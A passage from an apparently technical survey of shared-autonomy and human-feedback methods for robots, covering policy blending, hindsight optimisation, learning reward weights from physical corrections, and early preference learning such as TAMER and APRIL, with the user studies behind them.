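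Dragan and Srinivasa predicted the goal with methods from inverse reinforcement learning and proposed that α should rise with the robot's confidence in the prediction. In their experiments they used a simple measure of confidence, max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero.

They tested this with eight students who controlled the robot HERB through body tracking, so that its arm followed theirs. Each student had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the trials, the researchers entered the right goal for the robot. In the other half, the robot predicted whichever object was closer, so it kept heading for the wrong one until the user had clearly moved towards the right one. The students tried a timid mode, in which α rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control, and an aggressive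 mode, in which the robot took over once confidence passed a threshold.

An average trial lasted about 28 seconds, and trials with the wrong goal took 30.1 seconds longer than trials with the right one. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but only because the robot was wrong half the time. Dragan and colleagues estimated that it would be faster if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. That threshold is based on eight people and two objects, so it is a rough guide at best.

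Every user was faster with the aggressive mode when the task was hard and the robot had the right goal. When the task was easy and the robot was right, half of them preferred the timid mode. Some preferred it even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and who the user is.

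In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa also reported from users' comments that people who had seen the robot go wrong stopped trusting the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right this time. Other users followed the robot's movements without realising they had lost control, because the robot was doing what they wanted anyway.

Users can also make their own goals easier to infer. Dragan and colleagues trained four new users by showing them which goal the robot predicted and with what probability. All four learned to exaggerate their reaches to the left or right, much as a legible robot does. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), HERB's average prediction score rose only from 0.19 to 0.27. With four other users and a simulated robot whose arm had human proportions and joints, the score rose from 0.21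 to 0.42. The users seem to have understood what to do, but HERB's body made it hard.

### Helping with every goal at once

Blending requires the robot to pick one goal, which is difficult when objects are close together. Suppose five cups stand in a cluster half a metre ahead. If the robot's confidence depends on distance, it gives no help until the hand is near a cup. If it depends on probability, each cup starts with about 20%, so the robot gives little help for most of the reach, even though the hand has to move forward whichever cup the user wants. Blending can also produce a movement that is worse than either command. If the user steers left around a vase and the planner steers right, an even blend goes straight into the vase.

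Javdani and colleagues therefore had the robot assist with all the goals at once, weighted by their probabilities. They credited Kris Hauser with an earlier planner of this kind, which required the cost function to be squared distance and assumed that no more information would arrive. They used the POMDP described earlier, in which the robot observes its position x but not the user's goal g.

The method needs a model of how a user with a given goal would move the joystick. Javdani and colleagues used the maximum entropy model from the taxi study, in which a user with goal g gives input u at position x with probability

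P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)).

Q_g(x, u) is the cost of giving that input now and then continuing towards g in the same noisy way. V_g(x) combines these costs over all possible inputs so that the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives the belief after a series of inputs:

P(g | inputs) ∝ P(g) × P(u₁ | x₁, g) × P(u₂ | x₂, g) × …

To choose an action a, the robot needs to know how good that action is when the goal is uncertain. An exact answer would have to consider every input the user might give later and how each would change the belief, which is too much to compute. Hindsight optimisation replaces it with a weighted average:

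Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u).

Here b(g) is the belief in goal g, and Q_g(x, a, u) is the cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally for g. The robot takes the action with the lowest average cost under this belief. This choice would be optimal if the robot learned the true goal immediately after acting. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues calculated each Q_g as if the user would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish alone. They also added the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's command to the cost, to penalize the robot for overriding the user.

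In the legibility example, the two cups are 40 cm ahead of the hand, with A to the right and B to the left. Suppose the robot thinks each cup is equally likely to be the goal and tries to minimize the expected distance remaining. A 5 cm step straight ahead brings the hand 4.8 cm closer to both cups. A 5 cm step towards A brings it 5.0 cm closer to A but only 4.3 cm closer to B, an average of 4.7 cm. Going straight ahead is therefore best, and the robot can help at full strength with no idea which cup the user wants.

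Now suppose the hand is exactly between the cups, 10 cm from each. A step to the right gains as much distance on A as it loses on B, so at 50% no sideways step helps. Let p be the belief in A, let u be the sideways movement that the user commands, in centimetres to the right, and let a be the movement that the robot makes. The expected remaining distance plus the penalty for overriding the user is

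10 − (2p − 1)a + (a − u)²,

which is lowest when a = u + (2p − 1)/2. At p = 0.5 the robot does exactly what the user commands. At p = 0.7 it adds 0.2 cm to the right, and at p = 1 it adds 0.5 cm. Help that grows in proportion to confidence is what policy blending provides, so here the method behaves like blending. At the starting point, the same calculation adds almost 0.5 cm of forward movement at p = 0.5.

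Javdani and colleagues let only the user's inputs, not the hand's movement, change the belief. Many earlier predictors compared the hand's current position with its starting position. That works if the person makes all the movements, but in shared autonomy the robot makes some of them. If the robot alone had made the first half of the straight reach to A, such a predictor would raise its belief in A from 50% to 67%, as the watcher did, with no evidence from the user. The robot would then push harder towards A, and that push would count as further evidence. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by scoring each input at the position where the user gave it, so the belief stays the same if the user does nothing.

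The approximation also never leads the robot to move only to find out what the user wants, because it assumes that the goal is about to become known. Javdani and colleagues considered this an advantage, because users constantly provide information by moving the joystick and would probably be frustrated if the robot kept testing them. The argument is weaker for an assistant whose user gives one instruction and then leaves.

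*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) applies the same averaging to an assistant that follows instructions in ordinary language, and compares it with picking one goal at random, weighted by how likely the assistant believes each goal to be. In one case, the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable. Averaging was safer because it kept both goals within reach. But averaging does not protect a user when the assistant's belief is confidently wrong. It failed in a problem where the inferred goals were inaccurate, whereas the random choice sometimes helped.

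### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with policy blending in a study of ten people with robotics experience. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table, and participants picked up each object once with each system. Half of them used blending first. They moved the robot arm horizontally with one joystick and vertically with another. Both systems used the same goal predictor, and the blending system based its confidence on the distance to the nearest target.

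People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The researchers expected participants to prefer hindsight optimisation, since earlier studies had found that people would give up control for speed. But when asked how much they would like to use each system, participants rated blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), the mean was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study found no clear preference for either system, despite the clear gain in speed.

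Participants felt more in control with blending, although they recognised that hindsight optimisation was faster. One said that they got quicker with practice but still did not like "feeling it has a mind of its own". Joystick recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who preferred hindsight optimisation left most of the task to the robot and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because it was approaching the object in a way they did not want. The robot had a set of possible goal objects, but its cost function depended only on distance and did not account for how each person liked to reach.

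A heavier penalty for overriding the user would leave the user with more control but give up some of the speed. Javdani and colleagues suggested learning the cost function separately for each person. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) instead adjusted control by situation. The robot learned by reinforcement learning to give the user more control at decision points, where it could go either way around an obstacle or towards either of two goals. The user then chooses the route or goal, and the robot handles the movement between decision points.

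In 2017 the Carnegie Mellon group extended hindsight optimisation to human-robot teaming, in which the robot works beside a person instead of under their control. The robot still infers the person's goal, but uses that inference to choose work that fits around theirs. The approach reached goals faster than methods that predict one goal and act on it, with less idle time for people and fewer collisions between person and robot.

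### Hidden goals outside robotics

Computer scientists had already described software assistance as a decision problem with a hidden goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, analysed how hard such problems are, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, gave a fuller account. They had in mind desktop assistants that sort email or find files, and homes that open doors and switch on appliances.

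In a hidden-goal Markov decision process, the user first chooses one of a finite set of goals, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and keeps it throughout. The user and the assistant then take turns, though the assistant may choose to do nothing. The assistant observes the state and the user's actions, but not the goal. They share the same rewards, which depend on the user's goal. The assistant is given a fixed policy that describes how the user behaves under each goal, and it has to maximise the expected total reward. Each possible goal defines an ordinary Markov decision process, and the assistant has to work out which one it is in.

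Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. Every known method for solving PSPACE-complete problems can take an enormous amount of time. The proof relies on a user who acts at random and reveals nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They called such cases pathological and looked for a version of the problem closer to real assistance.

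One approach is to assume that the user can reach the goal alone, accepts help whenever it serves the goal, and can otherwise ignore it without penalty. The assistant offers help with one possible next action at a time and earns one point when the user accepts. A simple policy is to offer the help the user is most likely to accept, without planning ahead. On average, this policy scores nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. The shortfall is at most the entropy of the initial distribution over goals, which measures the assistant's uncertainty at the start.

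The reason is clearest when the user always acts the same way under a given goal. Suppose the assistant offers help with action X, but the user refuses and does Y. The assistant must have given the goals that fit this response a total probability of at most half, or it would have offered help with Y. Each refusal therefore rules out at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely folders, the entropy is three bits, and the assistant can make at most three useless offers before it knows which folder the user wants.

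Fern and colleagues tested their methods with people in two simple computer games, and on finding folders on a desktop computer, where the assistant offered shortcuts to the predicted folder. Users did substantially less work in all three. On the folder task, the general method compared favourably with a system that other researchers had designed by hand for it.

The hidden-goal model originated outside human-robot interaction. Javdani and colleagues cited Fern and Tadepalli, as well as work from 2011 and 2012 on computer-game characters that infer a player's intentions and help. Javdani and colleagues added a way to use the model for continuous motion, fast enough for joystick control, when the user and the assistant are moving the same arm. They also measured how people felt about the help, which is not covered by a proof about optimal assistance.

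### When no known goal fits

All of these methods start from a list of possible goals. If the user wants something that is not on the list, the robot will help with the wrong thing. It may also be confident in the wrong goal, because the probabilities of the listed goals must sum to 1, as they did in the legibility formula. Suppose a user's movements have a likelihood of exp(−20) under one known goal and exp(−25) under the other. Both are tiny, but the first is 148 times larger, so the robot gives that goal a probability of 99.3%.

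Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, measured instead how well each goal explains the input in absolute terms. They used β from the noisily rational model, which researchers usually fix in advance, often at 1. Zurek and colleagues estimated it separately for each goal. Leaving out a small constant from the prior, the estimate is

β = tk / 2E,

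where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot moves, and E is the extra cost of the user's path compared with the best path to that goal. The user's share of control is 1/β, or all of it if β is below 1. After 10 steps in three dimensions, an extra cost of 3 gives β = 5, so the user has 20% of the control and the robot has 80%. An extra cost of 30 gives β = 0.5, and the robot leaves the user in full control. If β is low for every known goal, the robot asks the user to demonstrate the task, learns a new cost function by inverse reinforcement learning, and adds it to its list.

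Eleven people tested the new method by controlling a simulated arm from a keyboard, because the pandemic ruled out a study with a real robot. When they moved the arm to a goal on the robot's list, the new method did about as well as policy blending, and both took less effort than having no help. They then did two tasks the robot did not know: moving to a goal that was not on its list, and pouring from a cup, for which it had no cost function. Blending pulled them towards a known goal, so they had to work against it. With the new method, they made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, and did about as well as with no help. After five demonstrations of each task, the robot could assist with both, and users needed less effort than they did alone.

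Zurek and colleagues acknowledged that a very clumsy user who wants a known goal may look like someone who wants a new one. The robot would then withdraw its help from a person who especially needs it. β measures only how well the known goals fit the movements, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine had built a system that needs neither a list of goals nor a model of the user. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the state of the environment and the user's input. The system discards actions whose estimated value is too low and takes the remaining action closest to the one the user chose. It therefore corrects a user who is about to crash but leaves one who is steering well in control. They tested the system on a video game about landing a spacecraft and, in a small pilot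 study, on a real quadcopter. It still needs a reward signal during training to show whether the user got what they wanted, so it moves the problem of specifying goals to the training stage.

A robot can also help without asking what the user wants. In 2020, Yuqing Du, Dragan and others proposed that an assistant should increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the state that follows:

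empowerment = max I(actions; future state).

If each action has only one possible outcome, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states they can reach. Someone who can get to four rooms has two bits of empowerment. If a robot unlocks a door that leads to four more rooms, the person has three bits, and the robot has helped without predicting which room they will enter.

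This avoids the harm of helping with the wrong goal, and Du and colleagues found that it worked better than goal inference when the goal was ambiguous or missing from the robot's list. But when the robot does know the goal, this method ignores useful information. Someone who wants coffee would rather have the mug brought to the table than every cupboard opened. The measure also counts only one person's options, so a robot could increase them in ways that harm someone else in the house.

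Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Oh and colleagues had done something similar with a robot arm at a fork in its path.

### Users who adapt to the help

Javdani and colleagues assumed that users move the joystick as they would without help, but some of their participants learned to leave most of the work to the robot. Aronson and Short (2024) found more direct evidence that people adapt on purpose. In one study, participants noticed when the assistance changed and worked out how to adjust their own control to score higher. In another, held in a public space, people managed to pick up a cup even though the assistance steered the robot towards the wrong goals.

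When users adapt to a robot, they can compensate for its mistakes, which makes it more robust but also makes their inputs harder to interpret. A hard push to the left may mean the user wants the left-hand cup, or only that the robot has been pulling too far to the right. A model of an unassisted user would treat both pushes as the same evidence about the user's goal.

Recent research models how assistance affects the user. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the user has limits, such as an imperfect memory of what they have seen, and acts on beliefs that may be wrong. The assistant infers those limits and the user's current state of mind from the interaction so far, and uses them to predict how the user will respond to help. It is penalized for the computation each intervention takes and the attention it demands from the user. Javdani and colleagues' robot was penalized only for departing from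 the user's command, so it could not account for help that was correct but distracting.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses an assistance game, in which the person is a player who can choose actions to inform the robot. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which. At most stages, a block can go on top or at the side. When the person puts a block on top, the robot's inference should depend on what they would have done if they had wanted the other shape. If they put a block on top 90% of the time for one shape and 10% for the other, a robot that initially gives each shape a 50% chance should raise the first shape's to 90%. If they do so half the time for either shape, the robot should stay at 50%. The same action can therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on the person's whole policy, and people may change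 that policy once they know the robot is learning from them.

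## Learning a reward from physical corrections

Javdani and colleagues' robot treated joystick input only as evidence of the user's goal, so when people pushed against the robot, it could not learn how they wanted it to move. Other researchers used corrections to infer how a person wants a task done, such as how close a mug may come to a laptop.

### Coactive learning

A robot that learns from demonstrations needs someone who can show it a good path. This is difficult with a seven-jointed arm, because the demonstrator has to position the whole arm correctly at every moment. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) used coactive learning, in which the robot proposes a path and the user only has to improve it slightly. This works a little like a search engine, where few users could name the best web page for a query,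 but they can easily click on a better result than the top one.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, gave a fuller account. Their robot samples several paths and ranks them by a weighted sum of features. The user can click on a path that looks better than the top one, or take hold of the arm and move one point of the path. The robot then updates its weights:

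new weights = old weights + features of the user's path − features of the robot's path.

Jain and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret, the average gap in the user's hidden score between the robot's path and the best possible path. If each correction closes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of this gap, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of corrections, so four times as many corrections halve it. Small improvements are enough, but a user who closes a tenth of the gap each time needs 100 times as many corrections for the same guarantee as one who always shows the best path.

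The proof relies on the robot always proposing the path it scores highest. The user's path therefore cannot score higher under the current weights, which keeps the weights from growing faster than the square root of the number of corrections. But every real improvement also aligns the weights more closely with the user's. The total improvement therefore cannot grow faster than the square root either, so the average improvement left to make must shrink. The guarantee assumes that the user's score is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If users keep giving corrections that fall short of the required fraction, the upper bound on regret does not shrink to zero.

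To test the method, the researchers had experts rate 1,300 paths for a supermarket checkout robot, then measured how well different methods ranked them (a score of 1 is perfect). Over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning averaged 0.89, compared with 0.57 for hand-coded preferences. An online version of maximum margin planning scored 0.45, because it treated every correction as the best possible path and so accumulated contradictory examples.

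Five students then each trained a real robot on ten checkout tasks. On average, each task took 5.5 minutes, with about three clicks and two arm adjustments, and the students rated their own results 3.8 out of 5. The study was small, but it shows that people without special training could teach the robot quickly.

### A push as evidence

In coactive learning, the robot uses a correction to improve its next attempt, but a person who pushes a moving arm usually wants it to change what it is doing now. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The most common method, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if a spring attached it to the planned path. The arm gives way when pushed, which makes contact safer, but returns to its path when the person lets go. If the robot is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to keep holding the arm down until the movement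 ends.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that such a push is often intentional. The robot had already chosen the best path under its own reward function, so a person's need to intervene suggests that the reward function is wrong. (Alignment researchers had already applied similar reasoning to a person who switches a machine off.)

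"Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction" modelled the problem as a POMDP in which the reward weights are hidden and each push is an observation. Solving it exactly would be too slow to control a moving arm, so the paper made three simplifications. The robot plans as if the hidden quantity will become known at the next step, as in the work of Javdani and colleagues. It keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief, and it reasons about whole paths instead of individual movements.

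While someone is pushing, the robot repeats four steps:

1. It deforms the planned path in the direction of the push. The change spreads smoothly to neighbouring points, while the start and end stay fixed. The robot treats the result as the path the person wanted.
2. It calculates the features of the planned path and the deformed path.
3. It shifts the reward weights by the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it, still giving way to further pushes.

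The third step is

θ_new = θ + α[Φ(deformed path) − Φ(planned path)],

where θ is the list of weights, Φ is a path's list of feature totals, and α is a positive number that sets how fast the robot learns.

In this example with invented numbers, a robot is carrying a mug past a laptop. The reward has two features, the mug's average distance from the laptop and its average height above the table, both in units of 10 cm. Both weights start at zero, and a fixed penalty discourages long paths. The planned path has a distance of 2 and a height of 5. Someone pushes the arm away from the laptop but also presses it down slightly, so the deformed path has a distance of 3 and a height of 4.5. The features change by +1 and −0.5, so with α = 1, the laptop weight becomes 1 and the height weight −0.5. If the planner can choose among three paths, their scores change as follows.

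| Path | Distance from laptop | Height | Length penalty | Score before push | Score after push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Wide | 4 | 5 | 3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Wide and low | 4 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −1 |

The robot switches from the direct path to the wide, low one. This takes the mug further from the laptop than the push did, and the person can let go. But it also lowers the mug a long way, which the person may not have wanted.

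The update has almost the same form as the one in coactive learning, as Bajcsy and colleagues pointed out. Their contribution was to derive it from a model of the person and use it during the task. They assumed that people are noisily rational and dislike effort:

P(deformed path) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(deformed path) − λ × squared size of the change).

λ (lambda) sets how much the person minds the effort of pushing. Before any push, the robot's uncertainty about the weights follows a bell curve around their starting values, with variance α. After some approximation, the most probable weights are the starting values plus α times the sum of all the feature differences so far. A designer who is less sure of the starting weights should therefore choose a larger α, and the robot will learn faster from each push.

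In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used simulations to measure how much the simplifications worsened performance. In a simple task with one unknown weight, the fast method had a normalised regret of 0.62, versus 0.55 for a slower method that kept a full belief over the weight. They also compared the fast method with a robot that adopted each deformed path as its new plan without learning any weights. The learning robot avoided a laptop on its own after four corrections, while the other robot needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person. They noted that the most general version of the problem is an assistance game.

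### What people gained from a robot that learned

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm with ten participants, all of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the path they wanted, then asked them to correct the robot with as little effort as possible. Each participant did every task twice with the learning method and twice with ordinary impedance control.

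People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time than they did under impedance control, and its path was closer to the requested one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point scales, they rated its understanding of the task 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control, and its collaboration 4.8 against 1.8. On a scale where higher scores meant less effort, they gave the learning robot 5.1 and impedance control 1.25.

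Participants did not find the learning robot significantly more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. Legible motion might help, since a person who cannot tell what the robot has learned does not know whether to keep pushing.

The comparison favored the learning robot because a robot under impedance control cannot learn. The learning robot also had only one unknown weight in each task, for a feature that the researchers had chosen to match the mistake. The study shows that robots should not ignore pushes, but it gives little evidence of how well the method works when the robot has to work out what a push was meant to correct.

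### Unintended learning

People find it hard to change just one aspect of a robot arm's motion. Someone who pushes the arm to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup, and the update above treats both changes as intentional. The person must then correct what the robot has wrongly learned.

As a simple remedy, Losey and colleagues had the robot update only the weight of the feature that changed most. This assumes that a person tries to correct one thing at a time, though they can correct another a moment later. In the laptop example, the distance changed by 1 and the height by only 0.5, so the laptop weight would rise to 1 and the height weight would stay at 0. The direct path would then score 0, the wide path 1, and the wide and low path 0, so the robot would take the wide path without lowering the mug.

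A clumsy simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves had to correct the original robot at 5.24 time steps on average, and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56. Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm in two tasks. In one, the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot learned weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it was less likely to learn something false about the cup's angle, but it learned the right height less accurately. This may be because the robot learns nothing about height from a push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

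In both tasks, the robot that updated one feature at a time made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people said they had to undo fewer mistakes. But their corrections did not take significantly less time or force. The researchers had also told participants how each robot learned, so people without that explanation might do worse.

### Corrections that depend on each other

Updating one feature at a time does not help when a person deliberately makes one thing worse while correcting another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk et al., 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezes or stretches the bag and the second restores its shape. A robot that treats each push separately infers from the first that the person does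 not mind if the bag is squashed.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. For each possible reward function, they add up the rewards of the paths that the person's corrections produced, give less weight to earlier paths, and subtract a penalty for effort. They then compare this total, D, with D*, the highest total that anyone could have achieved with the same number of corrections:

P(corrections | reward) ≈ exp(D − D*).

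Squashing the bag lowers D. But if even the best sequence would briefly squash the bag, that lowers D* too, so the squashing is no longer strong evidence that the person does not care about the bag. Computing D* is slow because it involves choosing both when and how to push, so the robot does this in advance for each possible reward function.

Nine people corrected two real robot arms, five times each, while the robot tried to identify the right reward function from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of corrections, and 31% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it treated each correction separately. A third method used only the final path after all the corrections and succeeded 53% of the time, but it could not help during the task.

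In a simpler online test with 15 people and a single simulated robot, learning from only the final path worked about as well as learning from the sequence of corrections, so the order seems to matter most when people cannot fix everything at once. Real preferences are also unlikely to be limited to three candidates, and each additional candidate makes the advance computation longer.

### Pushes about something the robot does not represent

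All of these updates attribute a push to features that the robot already has. Suppose a robot has a feature for the cup's height but not its angle. If someone turns the cup upright and also moves it down in the process, the robot can only infer that they want it lower. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found that such a robot learned incorrect weights and moved back and forth. Keeping a full belief over the weights would not solve this, because it would cover only combinations of the known features.

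Their solution was to estimate β, the reliability parameter in the noisily rational model, from how efficient the push was:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, ‖u‖ is its size, k is the number of dimensions in which they can push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose k = 3, λ = 1, and the person lowers the cup by an amount that needed a push of only size 2, so ‖u*‖ = 2. If their push has size 2.2, β is about 1.8, and they were probably trying to lower the cup. If it has size 5 and is mostly sideways, β is about 0.07, and they were probably trying to do something else.

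The researchers used pushes whose purpose they knew to learn how β relates to p, the probability that the known features explain a push. The robot then multiplies its usual update by a probability based on p, so it learns normally from pushes those features explain and hardly at all from pushes they don't. Zurek and colleagues later used a similar estimate in shared autonomy.

Twelve people corrected a robot that either had or lacked the relevant feature. When the robot lacked the feature, the new method produced significantly better paths than ordinary updates (p = 0.001), and people reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about the same. However, people did not rate the robot using the new method significantly better at understanding or completing the task. The robot had avoided learning something false, but it still had not learned what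 people wanted.

The method can also fail when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. In another test, people guided the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for this, only for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a path also happened to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred with high confidence that this was the goal. Its confidence stayed low when the path passed close to the laptop. More varied examples can therefore expose a mistake that a single example may not.

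Bobu and colleagues expected this problem to get worse with more flexible reward models, because some reward function will nearly always fit a small amount of data. A low β also does not show whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people behave.

### Interventions in current robot models

Learning from pushes in this way requires a short list of features and a planner that can quickly find a good path for any weights. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that earlier robots that combined several kinds of feedback also needed either advance information about the possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best path. Both are hard to provide while a person is working beside the robot.

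Many recent robots run on large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These networks have no list of named features whose weights a push could change. People usually correct these robots by taking over through remote control, and the simplest way to use such an intervention is to train the network to imitate it.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell set out the basic method, DAgger, in 2011. The robot acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the robot reaches, and the robot trains on these actions along with the original demonstrations. This helps because a robot's mistakes lead it into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. In a 2019 version by Michael Kelly and colleagues, the expert decides when to take over from the robot.

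In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined this kind of copying with reinforcement learning in its model π∗0.6. People recorded whether each attempt at a task succeeded, and a second network learned to predict how close the robot was to finishing successfully. The company used these predictions to label the robot's actions as better or worse than expected, then trained the model to produce the better ones. It labelled every intervention by a human expert as better, assuming the expert was always right. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed them and roughly halved its failures.

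This system rewards the robot for finishing the task successfully and quickly. It does not infer this reward from human interventions, so they do not change it. If a person steers the arm away from a laptop, the model learns to copy the movement in similar scenes, but whether it also avoids a laptop somewhere else depends on how the network generalises. After the same correction, Bajcsy and colleagues' robot would plan around the second laptop too, but only if its designer had included laptops among its features.

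## Learning a reward from ratings and comparisons

A person who corrects a robot by pushing it has to be within reach and know how the motion should change. Judging a finished motion is easier, because someone who could not steer a seven-jointed arm can still say whether it did well or which of two attempts was better. Researchers first used praise and blame, then comparisons, and in 2017 they used comparisons to train deep neural networks. AI companies later applied this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models.

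### Teaching by praise

In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train a simulated character in a virtual kitchen by sending it positive and negative signals. According to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the character added each signal to the reward from its environment and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the total over time.

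According to *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019), people used the signal to guide the learner's next action as well as to reward it, gave more praise than blame, apparently to motivate the learner, and changed their teaching as they worked out how it learned. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats every signal as feedback on what has just happened, so if a trainer praises the character for facing the bowl, hoping that it will pick the bowl up, it may learn to stand and face the bowl.

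Knox and Stone interpreted the signal differently. An attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects, so they treated praise as a direct label on the action. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the signal that the trainer would give for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the version they tested, the prediction is a weighted sum of features, and each key press changes the weights:

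new weights = old weights + step size × (signal − prediction) × features.

Silence changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

In fast tasks, a key press arrives several actions late, so TAMER divides the credit among recent actions. In Mountain Car, one of the test tasks, a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a steep hill. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

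Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris and 19 train agents on Mountain Car, using one key for praise and another for blame. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared 66 lines on average, while the other methods the paper listed had cleared five or fewer by then. Human feedback helped the agents learn quickly, but the best of the other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. The advantage was smaller on Mountain Car, where agents with the worst trainers did somewhat worse than a well-tuned standard algorithm.

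The TAMER agent maximises only the next signal and leaves planning ahead to the trainer, so its prediction is not quite a reward function in the sense used so far. Knox later worked with Breazeal at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) argued that human feedback also lets users decide what counts as correct behaviour.

### Rankings and ratings of robot behaviour

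Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at a French computer science laboratory, started using comparisons through their work on swarm robotics. An engineer wants a certain behaviour from the whole swarm, so it is hard to write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. But an expert can watch the robots and say whether they did better than last time. In 2011, the three researchers used such judgements in a method called preference-based policy learning, which they extended in *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012).

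In each round, the robot demonstrates a new behaviour and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The robot scores a behaviour as w · u, where u lists the fraction of time it spent in each of many situations. It finds these situations by clustering its own sensor and motor readings, so nobody has to design the features. The weights should satisfy

w · u(better) − w · u(worse) ≥ 1

for every ranking so far, with a penalty for violations, as in maximum margin planning.

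APRIL also chooses which behaviour to demonstrate next. For each candidate, it takes the larger of the candidate's score and the current best behaviour's score, and approximates the average of this figure over all the weights that fit the rankings. Suppose the current best is worth 2. A candidate certain to be worth 2.5 gets 2.5. A candidate equally likely to be worth 5 or 0 has the same average value, but APRIL gives it (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and tries it first, because the robot can keep the old behaviour if the new one turns out badly.

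Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, with a program standing in for the expert. After about 15 rankings, APRIL did as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with a full expert demonstration. This is impressive for so few yes-or-no answers, but the program's answers were always consistent.

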